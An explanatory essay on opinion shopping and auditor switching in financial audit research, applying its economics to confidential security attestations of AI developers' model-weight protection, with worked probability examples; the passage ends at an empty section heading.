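# Opinion Shopping and Auditor Switching as Threats to Confidential Attestation

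## What are opinion shopping and confidential attestation?

Opinion shopping is choosing, keeping, changing or threatening to change an auditor to get a more favourable opinion. The term comes from financial auditing. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, traces complaints about the practice to a 1926 speech by George O. May of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse.

The same thing can happen wherever a company picks the outsider who vouches for it. An attestation is a statement by an outside professional on whether a company's claim meets stated criteria. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's annual accounts. An attestation is confidential when the company publishes the conclusion but keeps the report and the evidence behind it private. Security audits often work this way because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker.

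### The parties and the opinions

Attestation involves three parties. The company makes a claim about itself, such as that its accounts fairly show its profits and debts. The auditor checks the claim and writes an opinion. The reader, who may be an investor, lender, customer or regulator, acts on that opinion without being able to check the claim. *CPA Audit Quality* (1989), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the auditor as the "independent link" between managers and the people who rely on their figures. The US Supreme Court had stated the duty more strongly in 1984, holding that an auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to a company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public.

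The usual arrangement is in tension with that duty. As Rietberg points out, the company under audit selects and pays the auditor, and can replace it at any time, for any reason or none. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee, a group of board members independent of management, has formally chosen the auditor at listed American companies, but the company still pays the fee. In 2011 James Doty, who chaired the PCAOB, the American regulator of audit firms, spoke of the "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor".

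The company hopes to get a clean opinion, in which the auditor finds, without qualification or warning, that the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting standards. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for some stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts do not fairly present the company's position. An auditor who lacks the information to reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer. In a going-concern opinion, the auditor states substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business, which under American standards means for up to a year from the date of the accounts. Even accurate accounts may carry a going-concern warning, and companies dread it because it can depress the share price, bring a credit downgrade and make new capital hard to raise.

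Auditors of larger American companies also give an opinion on financial controls, the procedures by which a company prevents and catches errors in its books. The serious finding is a material weakness, which the regulator defines as a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016, *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*). If even one material weakness remains at the end of the year, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on the controls.

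An auditor can err by warning about a healthy company or by failing to warn about an unhealthy one. An opinion shopper wants the second error, a false clean opinion, which accounting researchers call a Type II error.

### What counts as opinion shopping

In 1988, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, defined opinion shopping as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that is meant to help the company reach its reporting objectives, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), who quote this definition in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, note that in everyday use the phrase just means changing auditors to get the opinion one wants.

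The everyday sense is looser about harm. It takes in a company that sincerely believes its auditor too strict and turns out to be right, whereas under the SEC's wording the accounting that the company wants must be of a kind that could mislead. In another respect, though, the everyday sense is the narrower one, because a company that stays with its auditor cannot be shopping at all. For the SEC in 1988 the search was enough. (Three years earlier, in a request for public comment that Rietberg quotes, the SEC had itself tied the term to a change of accountants.)

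Choi and colleagues make a related distinction between two motives for switching auditors. A company may switch "for a different view" because it expects a warning from its current auditor, thinks the warning undeserved, and wants a successor who reads the same facts differently. Or it may switch "for impaired independence", looking for a successor who will give way under pressure. They regard the SEC's definition as closer to impaired independence. Both companies end up with a clean opinion from a new auditor, so a reader who sees only the opinion cannot tell them apart.

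Auditors fairly point out that accounting involves judgement and that two honest professionals can disagree. Rietberg seems right to reject the comparison some make between a company that consults another auditor and a patient who gets a second opinion. A patient wants to know what is wrong and bears the consequences of a bad diagnosis. A company shopping for an opinion already knows which answer it wants and usually knows its own condition quite well, and the audit opinion is written for other people.

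### The forms it takes

Dismissing the auditor is the plainest form of opinion shopping. In a textbook case from Rietberg, a manufacturer wants to develop a new technology without years of research spending making its accounts look worse. Its finance staff propose to put the work in a new subsidiary, sell the subsidiary's stock to outsiders, and lend it the money in return for notes convertible into stock. The manufacturer would still dominate the subsidiary's board. Its auditor objects that the separation exists only on paper and insists on combining the two sets of accounts. The manufacturer asks a second firm, which is willing to keep them separate. When the first auditor refuses to change its position and warns of a qualified opinion, the manufacturer replaces it with the second firm.

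The manufacturer in that story also uses another form of opinion shopping, finding out what a rival auditor will accept before switching. In a real case from 1985, the SEC alleged that Broadview Financial Corporation had overstated its revenue and net income by about four million dollars. Broadview had approached four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its original auditor, before it found a firm that agreed with its accounting treatment. It restated its accounts without admitting or denying the charge.

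A company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. Each year, it can compare the opinion its current auditor is likely to write with the one a successor would write, and stay if it expects the current auditor's to be more favorable. Newton and colleagues therefore count both dismissals and retentions when looking for opinion shopping, and the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) likewise notes that it may mean keeping the current auditor. Outsiders have no event to notice when a company shops this way.

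A company can shop for an opinion without changing auditors. GAO counts a threat to change accountants as opinion shopping in itself when the company makes it to push through a doubtful accounting treatment. An auditor who knows that other firms would sign may even give way without being asked, and Rietberg suspects that the known cases of switching are only "the tip of the iceberg". The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits*, a rule that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, forbids officers and directors to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor where they knew, or should have known, that success could make the accounts materially misleading. However, an informal remark that the company may invite bids for next year's audit would be hard to bring under any of those verbs.

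The last form of opinion shopping takes place inside one audit firm. Large firms divide their work among local offices and put a partner in charge of each audit, and partners, like firms, differ in strictness. A company that dislikes one partner's judgement can press the firm for another partner or a different office. Because the same firm still signs the opinion, the company has not formally changed its auditor.

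### Ordinary reasons to change

Most changes of auditor probably have nothing to do with opinion shopping. Companies outgrow a small firm, merge with a company that uses a different auditor, or find a lower price. Rietberg calls this auditor shopping to distinguish it from opinion shopping. Rietberg also reports interviews from the mid-1980s in which 32% of companies that had recently changed auditors cited lower cost, 29% better service and 19% the need for a larger firm. Mergers accounted for 20% of the changes in 1984.

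Of the auditor changes covered in the same interviews, 19% followed a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, yet no company gave that as its reason. That share looks high, because published qualified opinions were rare at the time. It does not prove opinion shopping, because a company in trouble has other motives to change auditors, such as the fee. Some changes are also the auditor's choice. These are called resignations, while changes made by the company are called dismissals. A resignation may mean that the auditor refused to give the opinion the company wanted.

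A company's stated reasons for changing auditors are weak evidence, since a company that shops for opinions is unlikely to say so. In 1989, GAO found little if any evidence that opinion shopping took place to a significant extent, and it counted only three SEC enforcement actions between 1983 and 1987 that discussed it. These findings are consistent with the practice being either rare or common but hard to prove.

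### Confidential attestation and the one-page letter

Suppose an AI developer wants to show that it guards its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The weights are worth stealing because anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's restrictions on its use. The developer claims that its protection meets a certain security standard and hires an assessor, someone who examines security or AI systems, to check. For some weeks the assessor reads access records, interviews engineers and tries to copy the weights without permission. The assessor then writes a long report for the developer alone and a one-page attestation letter, which the developer publishes. The letter gives the assessor's name, the standard and the period under review, and states in one sentence that, in the assessor's opinion, the protection of the weights met the standard.

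There are good reasons to keep the long report private. Publishing it would help a thief by showing which systems hold the weights, who can reach them and which defences failed in the tests. Engineers may also speak less freely if they expect their words to be published. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details of safety and security are "legitimately confidential" and need an expert to interpret them. They recommend that auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted versions, and that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report.

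The reader of the one-page letter has only the letter. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private and write short opinions, but the reader of a financial audit has the accounts themselves and can compare them with last year's or a competitor's. A listed American company must also file a public notice when its auditor changes.

That reader cannot see what the assessor tested, what the developer placed out of bounds, or how close the decision was. An assessor who spent two months attacking the developer's systems and one who spent two days reading its policies could sign the same sentence. The reader also cannot tell whether the assessor drafted a qualified conclusion and dropped the qualification after an argument, with or without good reason. Brundage and colleagues observe that the contracts under which AI developers now give outsiders access are rarely public, and that developers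 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

The letter also omits any earlier assessments. A different assessor may have examined the protection of the weights last year and found it inadequate. Or the developer may have started with another assessor this spring, learned that several engineers could copy the weights without anyone's approval, ended the engagement under a confidentiality agreement, and hired a new assessor. In either case, the letter would look the same as one for a developer whose first and only assessor found nothing wrong.

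A hypothetical example shows how much abandoned engagements can matter. Suppose a developer's protection falls short of the standard, and any one assessor has a 20% chance of passing it anyway. If the developer must publish its first assessor's conclusion, it has a 20% chance of getting a false clean opinion. If it can hide bad results and try up to five assessors whose errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose also that half of all developers meet the standard and always receive a clean opinion. Then about 17% of clean opinions belong to developers that fall short if every developer has one try, and about 40% do if each has up to five. Real assessors who work from the same standard would tend to miss the same flaws, so extra tries would help a developer less than these figures suggest. But a developer that sounded out assessors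 before hiring one might need only a single try.

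## Why might an auditor give the client the opinion it wants?

A company can get a false clean opinion in two ways. An auditor may see the problem and yield to the company, or every auditor may report honestly and the company may select the one whose opinion suits it. Liability and professional discipline deter yielding, but they do much less to prevent selection, because nobody who signs an opinion has done anything wrong.

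### Yielding

In *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) argued that the pressure on auditors to yield comes from the start-up cost of learning a client's business and books, which makes the first audit more expensive than later ones. If the first audit costs the auditor $3.6 million and each later one $2 million, the incumbent can charge $2.4 million a year and still keep the client, because any rival would have to spend the $1.6 million in start-up costs again. Over four more years, the incumbent earns $1.6 million above its costs, ignoring interest.

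Rival auditors foresee this profit when they first bid, and competition makes them give it away in advance. The winner charges $2 million for the first year, loses $1.6 million on it, and earns the money back later. Accountants call this low-balling. American legislators and regulators have worried since the 1970s that an auditor who begins at a loss will give in to the client to avoid being replaced before recovering the money. DeAngelo answered that the first-year loss is gone whatever the auditor does next. The client's leverage comes from the profit the auditor still expects to earn from it, which economists call a client-specific quasi-rent, and that profit would exist even if a rule banned the initial discount.

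On these assumptions, the client has the most leverage early in the engagement. The auditor stands to lose $1.6 million at the end of the first year but only $0.8 million when two years remain. A successor that has just replaced a stricter firm may therefore have more reason to please the client than that firm did.

Now suppose that at the end of the first year the auditor finds something that calls for an adverse opinion. Giving it would raise the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, say from 10% to 60%. Honesty then costs the auditor 0.5 × $1.6 million, or $0.8 million, in expectation. If the auditor signs a clean opinion and someone later exposes it, damages and lost business will cost $10 million. With *p* as the chance of exposure, an auditor who cares only about money yields when

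*p* × $10 million < $0.8 million,

that is, when the chance of exposure is below 8%. Many auditors would of course refuse at much lower odds, out of conscience or professional pride. The calculation shows only which way the money pushes them.

Much of the $10 million comes from the auditor's other clients. An auditor with 50 other clients, each worth $1.6 million in future profit, has $80 million to protect and loses $10 million if exposure drives away one in eight. An auditor with five other clients would lose only $1 million on average at the same rate. If it faced no other penalty, yielding would be profitable unless exposure were at least 80% likely. DeAngelo's companion paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), treats the profits from other clients as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if caught, and concludes that larger firms should be more independent. Arruñada's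 *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats the spread of an auditor's fees over many clients as the main private safeguard of quality.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had yet shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, an assumption the rest of the argument depends on. They also found parts of the companion paper vague. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. A firm with a large bond has an obvious reason to report the breaches it finds, but it is less clear why it should also find more of them.

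The size of the future profit is uncertain too, and the fee may be a poor guide to it. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites research by Doogar and colleagues (2015) in which unusually high fees persisted even when the client changed auditors. That suggests the fees mostly cover the cost of auditing a difficult company, in which case the auditor may have little profit to lose if a client that pays unusually well leaves.

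Another difficulty is that the bond belongs to the firm, while a partner in a local office decides what to write. A client that brings in 1% of the firm's fees may bring in a third of that office's, and the partner's career may depend on keeping it. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested for this effect among American companies at risk of failure and found the opposite. The larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, apparently because their failure would do the auditor more harm. This is decent evidence that fear of exposure can outweigh fear of dismissal, at least where the client's accounts are public and its collapse would make the news.

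### What confidentiality does to the calculation

An auditor is exposed only if the hidden problem becomes public and someone then shows that the auditor knew or should have known about it. Suppose the problem has a 40% chance of becoming public over the relevant years and, if it does, outsiders have a 30% chance of showing that the auditor was at fault. The chance of exposure is then 12%, and an auditor facing the payoffs above does better to be honest.

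Both chances are likely to be smaller with a confidential attestation. A company cannot hide its bankruptcy, but a thief who copies model weights may leave no trace that outsiders ever see. Even if the theft becomes known, the assessor can reply that the thief used a route outside the agreed scope, or that the defences were sound during the period under review, and readers cannot check either claim from the letter. If the first chance stays at 40% and only the second falls, from 30% to 10%, the chance of exposure drops to 4%. Yielding then has an expected cost of $0.4 million, while honesty costs $0.8 million. For the two to be equal, exposure would have to cost the assessor $20 million.

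Courts can sometimes order the files released. Litigation losses helped bankrupt Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest accounting firm, in 1990. But investors who sue an auditor can compare the published accounts with what later happened. The reader of a one-page letter would have to persuade a court to release the report before knowing whether it contained anything damaging.

Secrecy also makes it easier to dismiss an auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor just after an adverse opinion invites questions, but a developer can quietly decline to renew a security assessor's contract without drawing any. If an adverse finding therefore raised the chance of dismissal by 80 percentage points instead of 50, the expected cost of honesty would rise to $1.28 million, and the auditor would gain by yielding whenever the chance of exposure was below 12.8%.

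Concern for its reputation still gives an auditor some reason to refuse. Simunic and Stein describe an earlier argument by Dopuch and Simunic that readers never see the details of the examination, so they must attach credibility to something they can observe, such as the auditor's name. This applies well to the attestation letter, where the name is nearly all the reader gets. But a reputation is worth protecting only while it lets the firm charge more than its rivals can, and a bad letter damages it only if somebody finds out that the letter was bad.

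### Selection among honest assessors

Even if assessors face no pressure and write exactly what they believe, a flawed company can raise its chance of passing by shopping among them. If each assessor catches a real flaw 70% of the time, independently of the others, a flawed company passes 30% of the time with one assessor. If the company may hire up to three in private and publish the first clean letter it gets, it fails only when all three catch the flaw. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so it passes 65.7% of the time.

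The example in the previous section assumed that sound companies always pass. Real assessors also raise false alarms, which gives a sound company an honest reason to try again. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies are flawed, and a sound company passes each try 95% of the time. With one assessor each, 120 flawed and 570 sound companies publish clean letters, and about 17% of the letters are false. With up to three private tries, about 263 flawed companies and nearly all of the 600 sound ones publish clean letters, and about 30% of the letters are false.

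The extra tries corrected mistaken verdicts against 30 sound companies, a real benefit that would be lost under a rule allowing only one attempt. But they also let through 143 more flawed companies, so more than four in five of the additional letters are false.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that assessors err independently, which will not fully hold for assessors who share a standard. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the second and third assessors would repeat the first's verdict. A flawed company would then pass 30% of the time however many assessors it hired, and 17% of clean letters would still be false. If all three instead reach the same verdict half the time and err independently the other half, a flawed company passes about 48% of the time, and about 25% of clean letters are false.

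Correlated errors make opinion shopping useless, but they also keep a board from learning anything by hiring a second assessor to check the first. However, a company that has failed one assessment will look for an assessor who works differently, and whose errors are therefore less correlated with the first assessor's.

Selection is even easier when assessors differ in strictness. Suppose three assessors catch flaws 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so the average is still 70%. A flawed company that knows these differences will choose the most lenient assessor and pass half the time at the first attempt. If that assessor also passes sound companies 95% of the time, and sound companies choose it too, about 26% of clean letters are false. No assessor has given in to a client, and a company that passes at the first attempt leaves no abandoned engagement to discover, which limits any remedy that relies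 on registering engagements.

| How companies find an assessor | Flawed companies that pass (of 400) | Sound companies that pass (of 600) | Clean letters that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor each | 120 | 570 | 17% |
| Up to three private tries, independent errors | 263 | 600 | 30% |
| Up to three private tries, same verdict half the time | 191 | 585 | 25% |
| One try with the assessor known to be most lenient | 200 | 570 | 26% |

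Selection and yielding can also reinforce each other. If flawed companies leave strict assessors for lenient ones, the strict firms shrink and the lenient ones grow, even if no assessor changes a judgement. A strict firm that notices the trend may wonder whether its standards are too high. If it then lowers them, even the people involved will find it hard to tell whether they changed their minds or gave in.

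Choi and colleagues draw a similar distinction, between switching "for a different view" and switching "for impaired independence", but theirs concerns what the company wants. A company that knows its defences are bad may look for an honest assessor who happens to be lenient. The assessor is then innocent, even though the company's motive is as bad as a briber's.

### Credit ratings

Economists have studied selection most closely in the market for credit ratings, where a debt issuer pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which every agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, but the issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. The published ratings are too high on average, even though no agency has inflated its own.

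If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, the higher of their two ratings exceeds the truth on average by 0.56 standard deviations of a single agency's error. With three agencies, the highest rating exceeds it by 0.85 standard deviations. The bias therefore grows with the number of agencies and with how much they typically disagree.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Shopping becomes worthwhile when an asset is complex enough for the ratings to differ more. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that more competition among agencies would make the problem worse. Their result depends on investors taking the published rating at face value and not allowing for the ratings they never saw.

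The protection of model weights looks much more like a complex asset than a simple one, because two competent assessors may well disagree about how capable an attacker to assume, or whether a strong control in one place makes up for a weak one elsewhere.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models both agencies that can understate risk to win business and issuers that can buy only the most favourable rating. Some investors trust whatever rating they read, but an agency that inflates a rating risks its reputation if the asset later fails. In this model, too, competition can make the market less efficient, because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures that would damage an agency's reputation are less likely.

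The harm from selection depends partly on what the reader knows. In the example of the 1,000 companies, a reader who knows that companies can make three private attempts will treat a clean letter as 70% reliable, while a reader who doesn't know this will treat it as 83% reliable. The better-informed reader is right on average but still cannot tell which clean letters are correct. A company that passed on its first attempt would like to stand out by saying so, but it cannot easily prove that it never hired another assessor, and a company on its third assessor can make the same claim.

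### Models that find less danger

Several theorists doubt that the threat of dismissal damages independence as much as DeAngelo's account implies. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, examined the value of being the incumbent auditor and concluded that it endangers independence only under limited conditions. A company's threat to leave is credible only if it would be better off with another auditor. If every auditor would object to the same accounting, the company would pay to switch and then face the same objection. The threat is therefore dangerous only when auditors disagree, or when the company believes they do. This result is more reassuring when a standard is precise than when it asks for "appropriate" protection and leaves the assessor to decide what that means.

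Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, asked what outsiders would infer from a change of auditor. If the company and the auditor know the same things about the company's condition, and the accounts can convey them, then in almost every version of the model the company never replaces its auditor. If companies with bad news tried to replace theirs, investors would take any replacement as a sign of bad news and assume that each of these companies was in the group's average condition. The least bad companies would then do better to keep their auditors and let the accounts show their actual condition. Once they dropped out, the average among the rest would be worse, so the next least bad would drop out too, and so on until no company gained by a change.

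The result is different if the company knows more than the auditor and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows. Dye found that replacement then becomes more likely as the company's information improves and the auditor's gets worse. Some companies that dismiss a critical auditor are therefore sound, and the auditor was wrong about them. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, favour this explanation for companies that move between offices of one audit firm. It assumes that the company is right about itself, which is a strong assumption in security. A developer knows about controls that an assessor overlooked, but one reason to hire an assessor is to find flaws that the developer's own engineers have missed.

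Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, examined how investors' response to a dismissal affects the auditor's independence. A company that expects its share price to fall if it dismisses its auditor has less reason to threaten dismissal. But the price may not fall, because investors interpret a switch according to which companies they think gain most from switching. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), a later auction model, found that when a company puts its audit out to tender, investors learn something whether it keeps or replaces its auditor. In both models, the decision can inform investors only if they learn of it.

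Lu (2006), in *Does Opinion Shopping Impair Auditor Independence and Audit Quality?*, most directly challenges the idea that opinion shopping compromises auditors. Lu modelled companies that both threaten dismissal and shop for opinions, and found that neither the old auditor nor the new one loses its independence, and that the new auditor's audit is better than the old one's. In the model, investors and the new auditor both react to the switch, which reduces what the company gains from it. This is plausible, because a new auditor who knows that the client has just left another firm has good reason to look closely at whatever the two may have disagreed about.

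Yet Lu also found that switching makes understatements in the accounts less likely and overstatements more likely. Selection would produce this pattern because companies leave when they expect a harsh report. Switching therefore removes some reports that were too harsh and replaces some accurate bad ones with mistaken good ones. Published accounts can become more favorable even when auditors keep their independence, and a reader of those accounts may not care much whether selection or a loss of independence was responsible.

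Lu's result also relies on people reacting to the switch, and under a confidential attestation they may have nothing to react to. The reader of the letter, and perhaps the successor too, will not know that an earlier assessor existed. Take away both reactions and most of what restrains the shopper in the model goes too. (Choi and colleagues present their findings on American companies as contradicting Lu even where changes of auditor are public.)

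Companies that switch could also get better opinions without shopping for them. In *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, Deng, Li and Zhou model a tender in which the incumbent knows how costly or risky the client is to audit and the rival does not. Suppose half of all clients cost $1 million to audit and half cost $2 million. A rival who bids the average, $1.5 million, will lose the cheap clients, because the incumbent can undercut it, and win the expensive ones, because the incumbent would lose money by matching the bid. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful rival bids higher to allow for it, but in the model costly clients are still more likely to switch.

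Those clients' auditors are also more likely to approve a favourable report by mistake. Companies that switch therefore receive more favourable reports than companies that stay, even though nobody set out to buy an opinion. Deng and colleagues rightly warn researchers not to treat every improved opinion after a switch as evidence of shopping. Their result depends on the incumbent auditor knowing more than its rivals about the client's audit costs. Under this explanation, neither the company nor the auditor is guilty of shopping, but the reader still has a favourable report that is more likely than usual to be wrong.

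Fees might help to separate these explanations. Choi and colleagues reason that an auditor will want to be paid for giving up its independence, so a successor that yields should charge more than one that sincerely reads the facts differently. In the model by Deng and colleagues, clients that switch can expect to pay less overall. A high fee after a switch would therefore be weak evidence for yielding and against the winner's curse. It would be only weak because a company in trouble also takes more work to audit.

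## Do companies get better opinions by changing auditors?

Early American studies suggested that companies do not get better opinions by changing auditors. Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another one than companies that stayed. Smith (1986) examined 139 auditor changes that followed an opinion that was not clean and, according to Choi and colleagues, suspected opinion shopping in only five. Krishnan (1994) also found no general improvement after a switch, but found that auditors had been stricter with the companies that left than with those that stayed, which is a possible motive for switching.

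At face value, these companies tried to escape strict auditors but got no better opinions from the next ones. American researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

### The right comparison

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, objected that the early studies had made the wrong comparison. They compared the new auditor's opinion with the old auditor's last one, which covered the previous year. A company's gain from switching is the difference between the new auditor's opinion and the one the old auditor would have given for the same year, but that second opinion is never observed.

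Suppose a company with a clean opinion begins to run out of cash, and its auditor tells it that this year's report will include a going-concern warning. The company dismisses the auditor and gets a clean opinion from a successor. A researcher who compares the two published opinions sees that both are clean and records no improvement, although the company avoided a warning by switching.

The early studies also assumed that only companies that changed auditors could be shopping for opinions, so they left out companies that kept a lenient auditor to get a favorable opinion.

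Lennox's method has three steps. The first is to estimate how auditors decide. For each company and year, the researcher records whether the opinion was bad and fits an equation of this form:

chance of a bad opinion = Φ(*a* + *bL* + *cX* + *D*(*d* + *eL* + *fX*))

*L* is 1 if last year's opinion was bad and 0 if it was clean. *X* stands for the company's size, profits, debts and similar facts. *D* is 1 if the company has a new auditor and 0 if it kept the old one. The sum in the brackets is a score, which the function Φ, taken from the normal curve, turns into a probability. Statisticians call this a probit model. The terms multiplied by *D* allow for new auditors responding differently from incumbents to the same facts.

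The second step is to apply the equation to every company twice. Setting *D* to 0 gives *P*0, the chance of a bad opinion from the incumbent, and setting it to 1 gives *P*1, the chance of a bad opinion from a successor. One of these is the probability under the company's actual decision, and the other is the probability under the alternative.

The third step tests whether *P*1 − *P*0 predicts which companies dismiss their auditors, after controlling for other reasons for changing auditors, such as rapid growth. If dismissals are more common where *P*1 is lower than *P*0, companies are behaving as opinion shoppers would.

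Suppose a company has a 30% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and an 18% chance from a successor, a difference of −12 percentage points, and it dismisses its auditor. A second company has a 10% chance with its current auditor and a 15% chance with a successor, a difference of +5 points, and it keeps its auditor. Both count as shopping, because each chose the option with the lower chance of a bad opinion. The first company still has an 18% chance of a bad opinion. If it gets one and its previous opinion was clean, a before-and-after comparison would record the switch as a change for the worse.

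### Britain and the United States before 2002

Lennox first applied the method to data on British companies from 1988 to 1994. He found that the companies would have received bad opinions more often if each had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as earlier researchers had tended to do, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

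Britain did not require companies to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, while American companies had to file a public notice. The American studies might therefore have found nothing because American companies had less to gain from switching. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) tested this by applying the British method to American companies between 1996 and 1998. The data covered 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases where the company kept its auditor. Lennox excluded resignations because companies do not choose them. About 7% of the opinions were bad, mostly because of going-concern warnings.

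In the American estimates, changing auditors lowered a company's chance of a bad opinion only if its previous opinion was bad. A change raised the company's score by 0.17 after a clean opinion and lowered it by 0.68 (0.85 − 0.17) after a bad one. Leaving the other terms aside, a company with a bad opinion last year and a 50% chance of another from its incumbent would cut that chance to about 25% by switching. For a company with a clean opinion last year, switching would raise a 5% chance of a bad opinion to about 7%.

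This pattern can occur even if no auditor yields to pressure from a client. An auditor who judged a company unfavorably last year will probably do so again, while a new auditor has no earlier judgment to repeat.

American companies did behave as opinion shoppers would. They were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the predicted gain from switching was larger, and the effect was highly significant. Switching had a predicted gain in 142 of the 828 dismissals, so Lennox attributes 17% of dismissals to opinion shopping. In those 142 cases, changing auditors cut the predicted chance of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686, it raised the chance by 1.7 points. The average improvement across all 828 was less than 2 points, which explains why researchers who looked at all switches together had found so little.

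An 18-point improvement in 142 cases comes to about 26 bad opinions avoided in three years, in a sample with 1,321 bad opinions.

The 17% is also inexact. A dismissal counts as shopping if *P*1 is below *P*0 by any margin, so some of the 142 companies probably left for a lower fee or better service. Some of the remaining 686 may also have found an unusually lenient auditor, which an estimate for successors in general would miss. To check for other motives, Lennox left out the 163 companies that had given a reason for the dismissal, most often the wish for a lower fee, and the result barely changed. This check is only modestly reassuring, because four in five companies gave no reason.

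The timing of the dismissals is better evidence, because it isn't used to classify them as shopping. Dismissals classified as shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year (median 28), compared with 105 days for the others (median 85). Lennox offers three explanations. A company may wait until it is fairly sure what its auditor will write, it may want to leave the successor little time to find problems, or it may need longer to find a compliant firm. A troubled company might also need longer to find any auditor, which would produce the same delay without shopping.

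### What happened to the companies that switched

If a company has simply found an auditor with a different honest view, its later accounts should be about as reliable as anyone else's. Choi and colleagues tested this on 30,333 company-years (one company in one year) from the United States between 2004 and 2012, which included 2,524 changes of auditor. They used Lennox's method to class 1,004 of these changes, or 40%, as opinion shopping.

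They first measured discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales for which customers still owe the money. Researchers estimate the accruals that a similar company would normally report and attribute the rest to managers' discretion. Large discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative, suggest that managers are distorting the accounts. With other characteristics held at their averages, discretionary accruals were 8.9% of the previous year's assets at companies that had switched auditors to shop for an opinion, and 4.0% at companies that had switched for other reasons.

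The companies classed as shoppers were also more likely to restate (withdraw and correct) their accounts later, and in particular to correct profits downwards. Companies that had switched auditors for other reasons restated less often than those that had kept theirs, so a change of auditor is not in itself a sign of bad accounts.

The shoppers also paid their new auditors more. Their fees were about 6% higher than those of other companies with new auditors in the full sample, and about 13% higher when Choi and colleagues compared only companies that had switched. They take this as a sign that the new auditors were giving up independence for money. They rejected the possibility that the higher fees paid for extra work on risky clients, because extra work should have produced better accounts. But an auditor can work hard on a company with bad accounts and still miss many of the problems. The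 fee result is also the less robust one. When Choi and colleagues matched each shopper with a similar company, the difference in fees was only marginally significant among companies that had switched, and not significant in the wider comparison.

The same four researchers later studied distressed American companies in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019). A company counted as distressed in any year when it made a loss or its operations used more cash than they brought in. The data covered 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies.

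In its summary of the study, the American Accounting Association reports that an estimated 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. That figure includes every company that stayed with its auditor when staying gave it the lower predicted chance of a warning, whatever its reason for staying. Suppose 10% of companies change auditors to save money, the rest stay for reasons unrelated to the opinion, and a successor would be stricter for 60% of both groups. The method would count 58% of companies as shoppers: the 54% that stay with a more lenient incumbent and the 4% that move to a more lenient successor.

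Among the companies classed as shoppers, 16% received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the others. This gap is hard to interpret because the method groups companies according to their predicted chance of a warning. A company with a clean opinion last year is usually more likely to get another if it keeps its auditor, and if it does, the method counts it as a shopper. Such companies would receive fewer warnings anyway.

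The 142 companies in the sample that filed for bankruptcy are more informative. Among them, 45% of shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of non-shoppers. Chung and colleagues then separated shoppers that had changed auditors from those that had stayed. Those that had changed had higher rates of false clean opinions and restatements than non-shoppers, while those that had stayed did no worse than non-shoppers.

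Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to the start-up costs that a new auditor has yet to recover, in line with DeAngelo's account. They add that a company willing to bear the cost of switching probably wants the better opinion badly and will press harder for it.

Companies that switched auditors to shop for a better opinion tended to go to firms outside the Big Four, the four largest audit firms. The audit firms and offices that took on more of these companies also did poorer work for their other clients. This suggests a weakness in the auditors, beyond any deal with a particular client, but it doesn't show whether they gave in to clients or were just not very good at auditing.

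### Partners, offices and estimates

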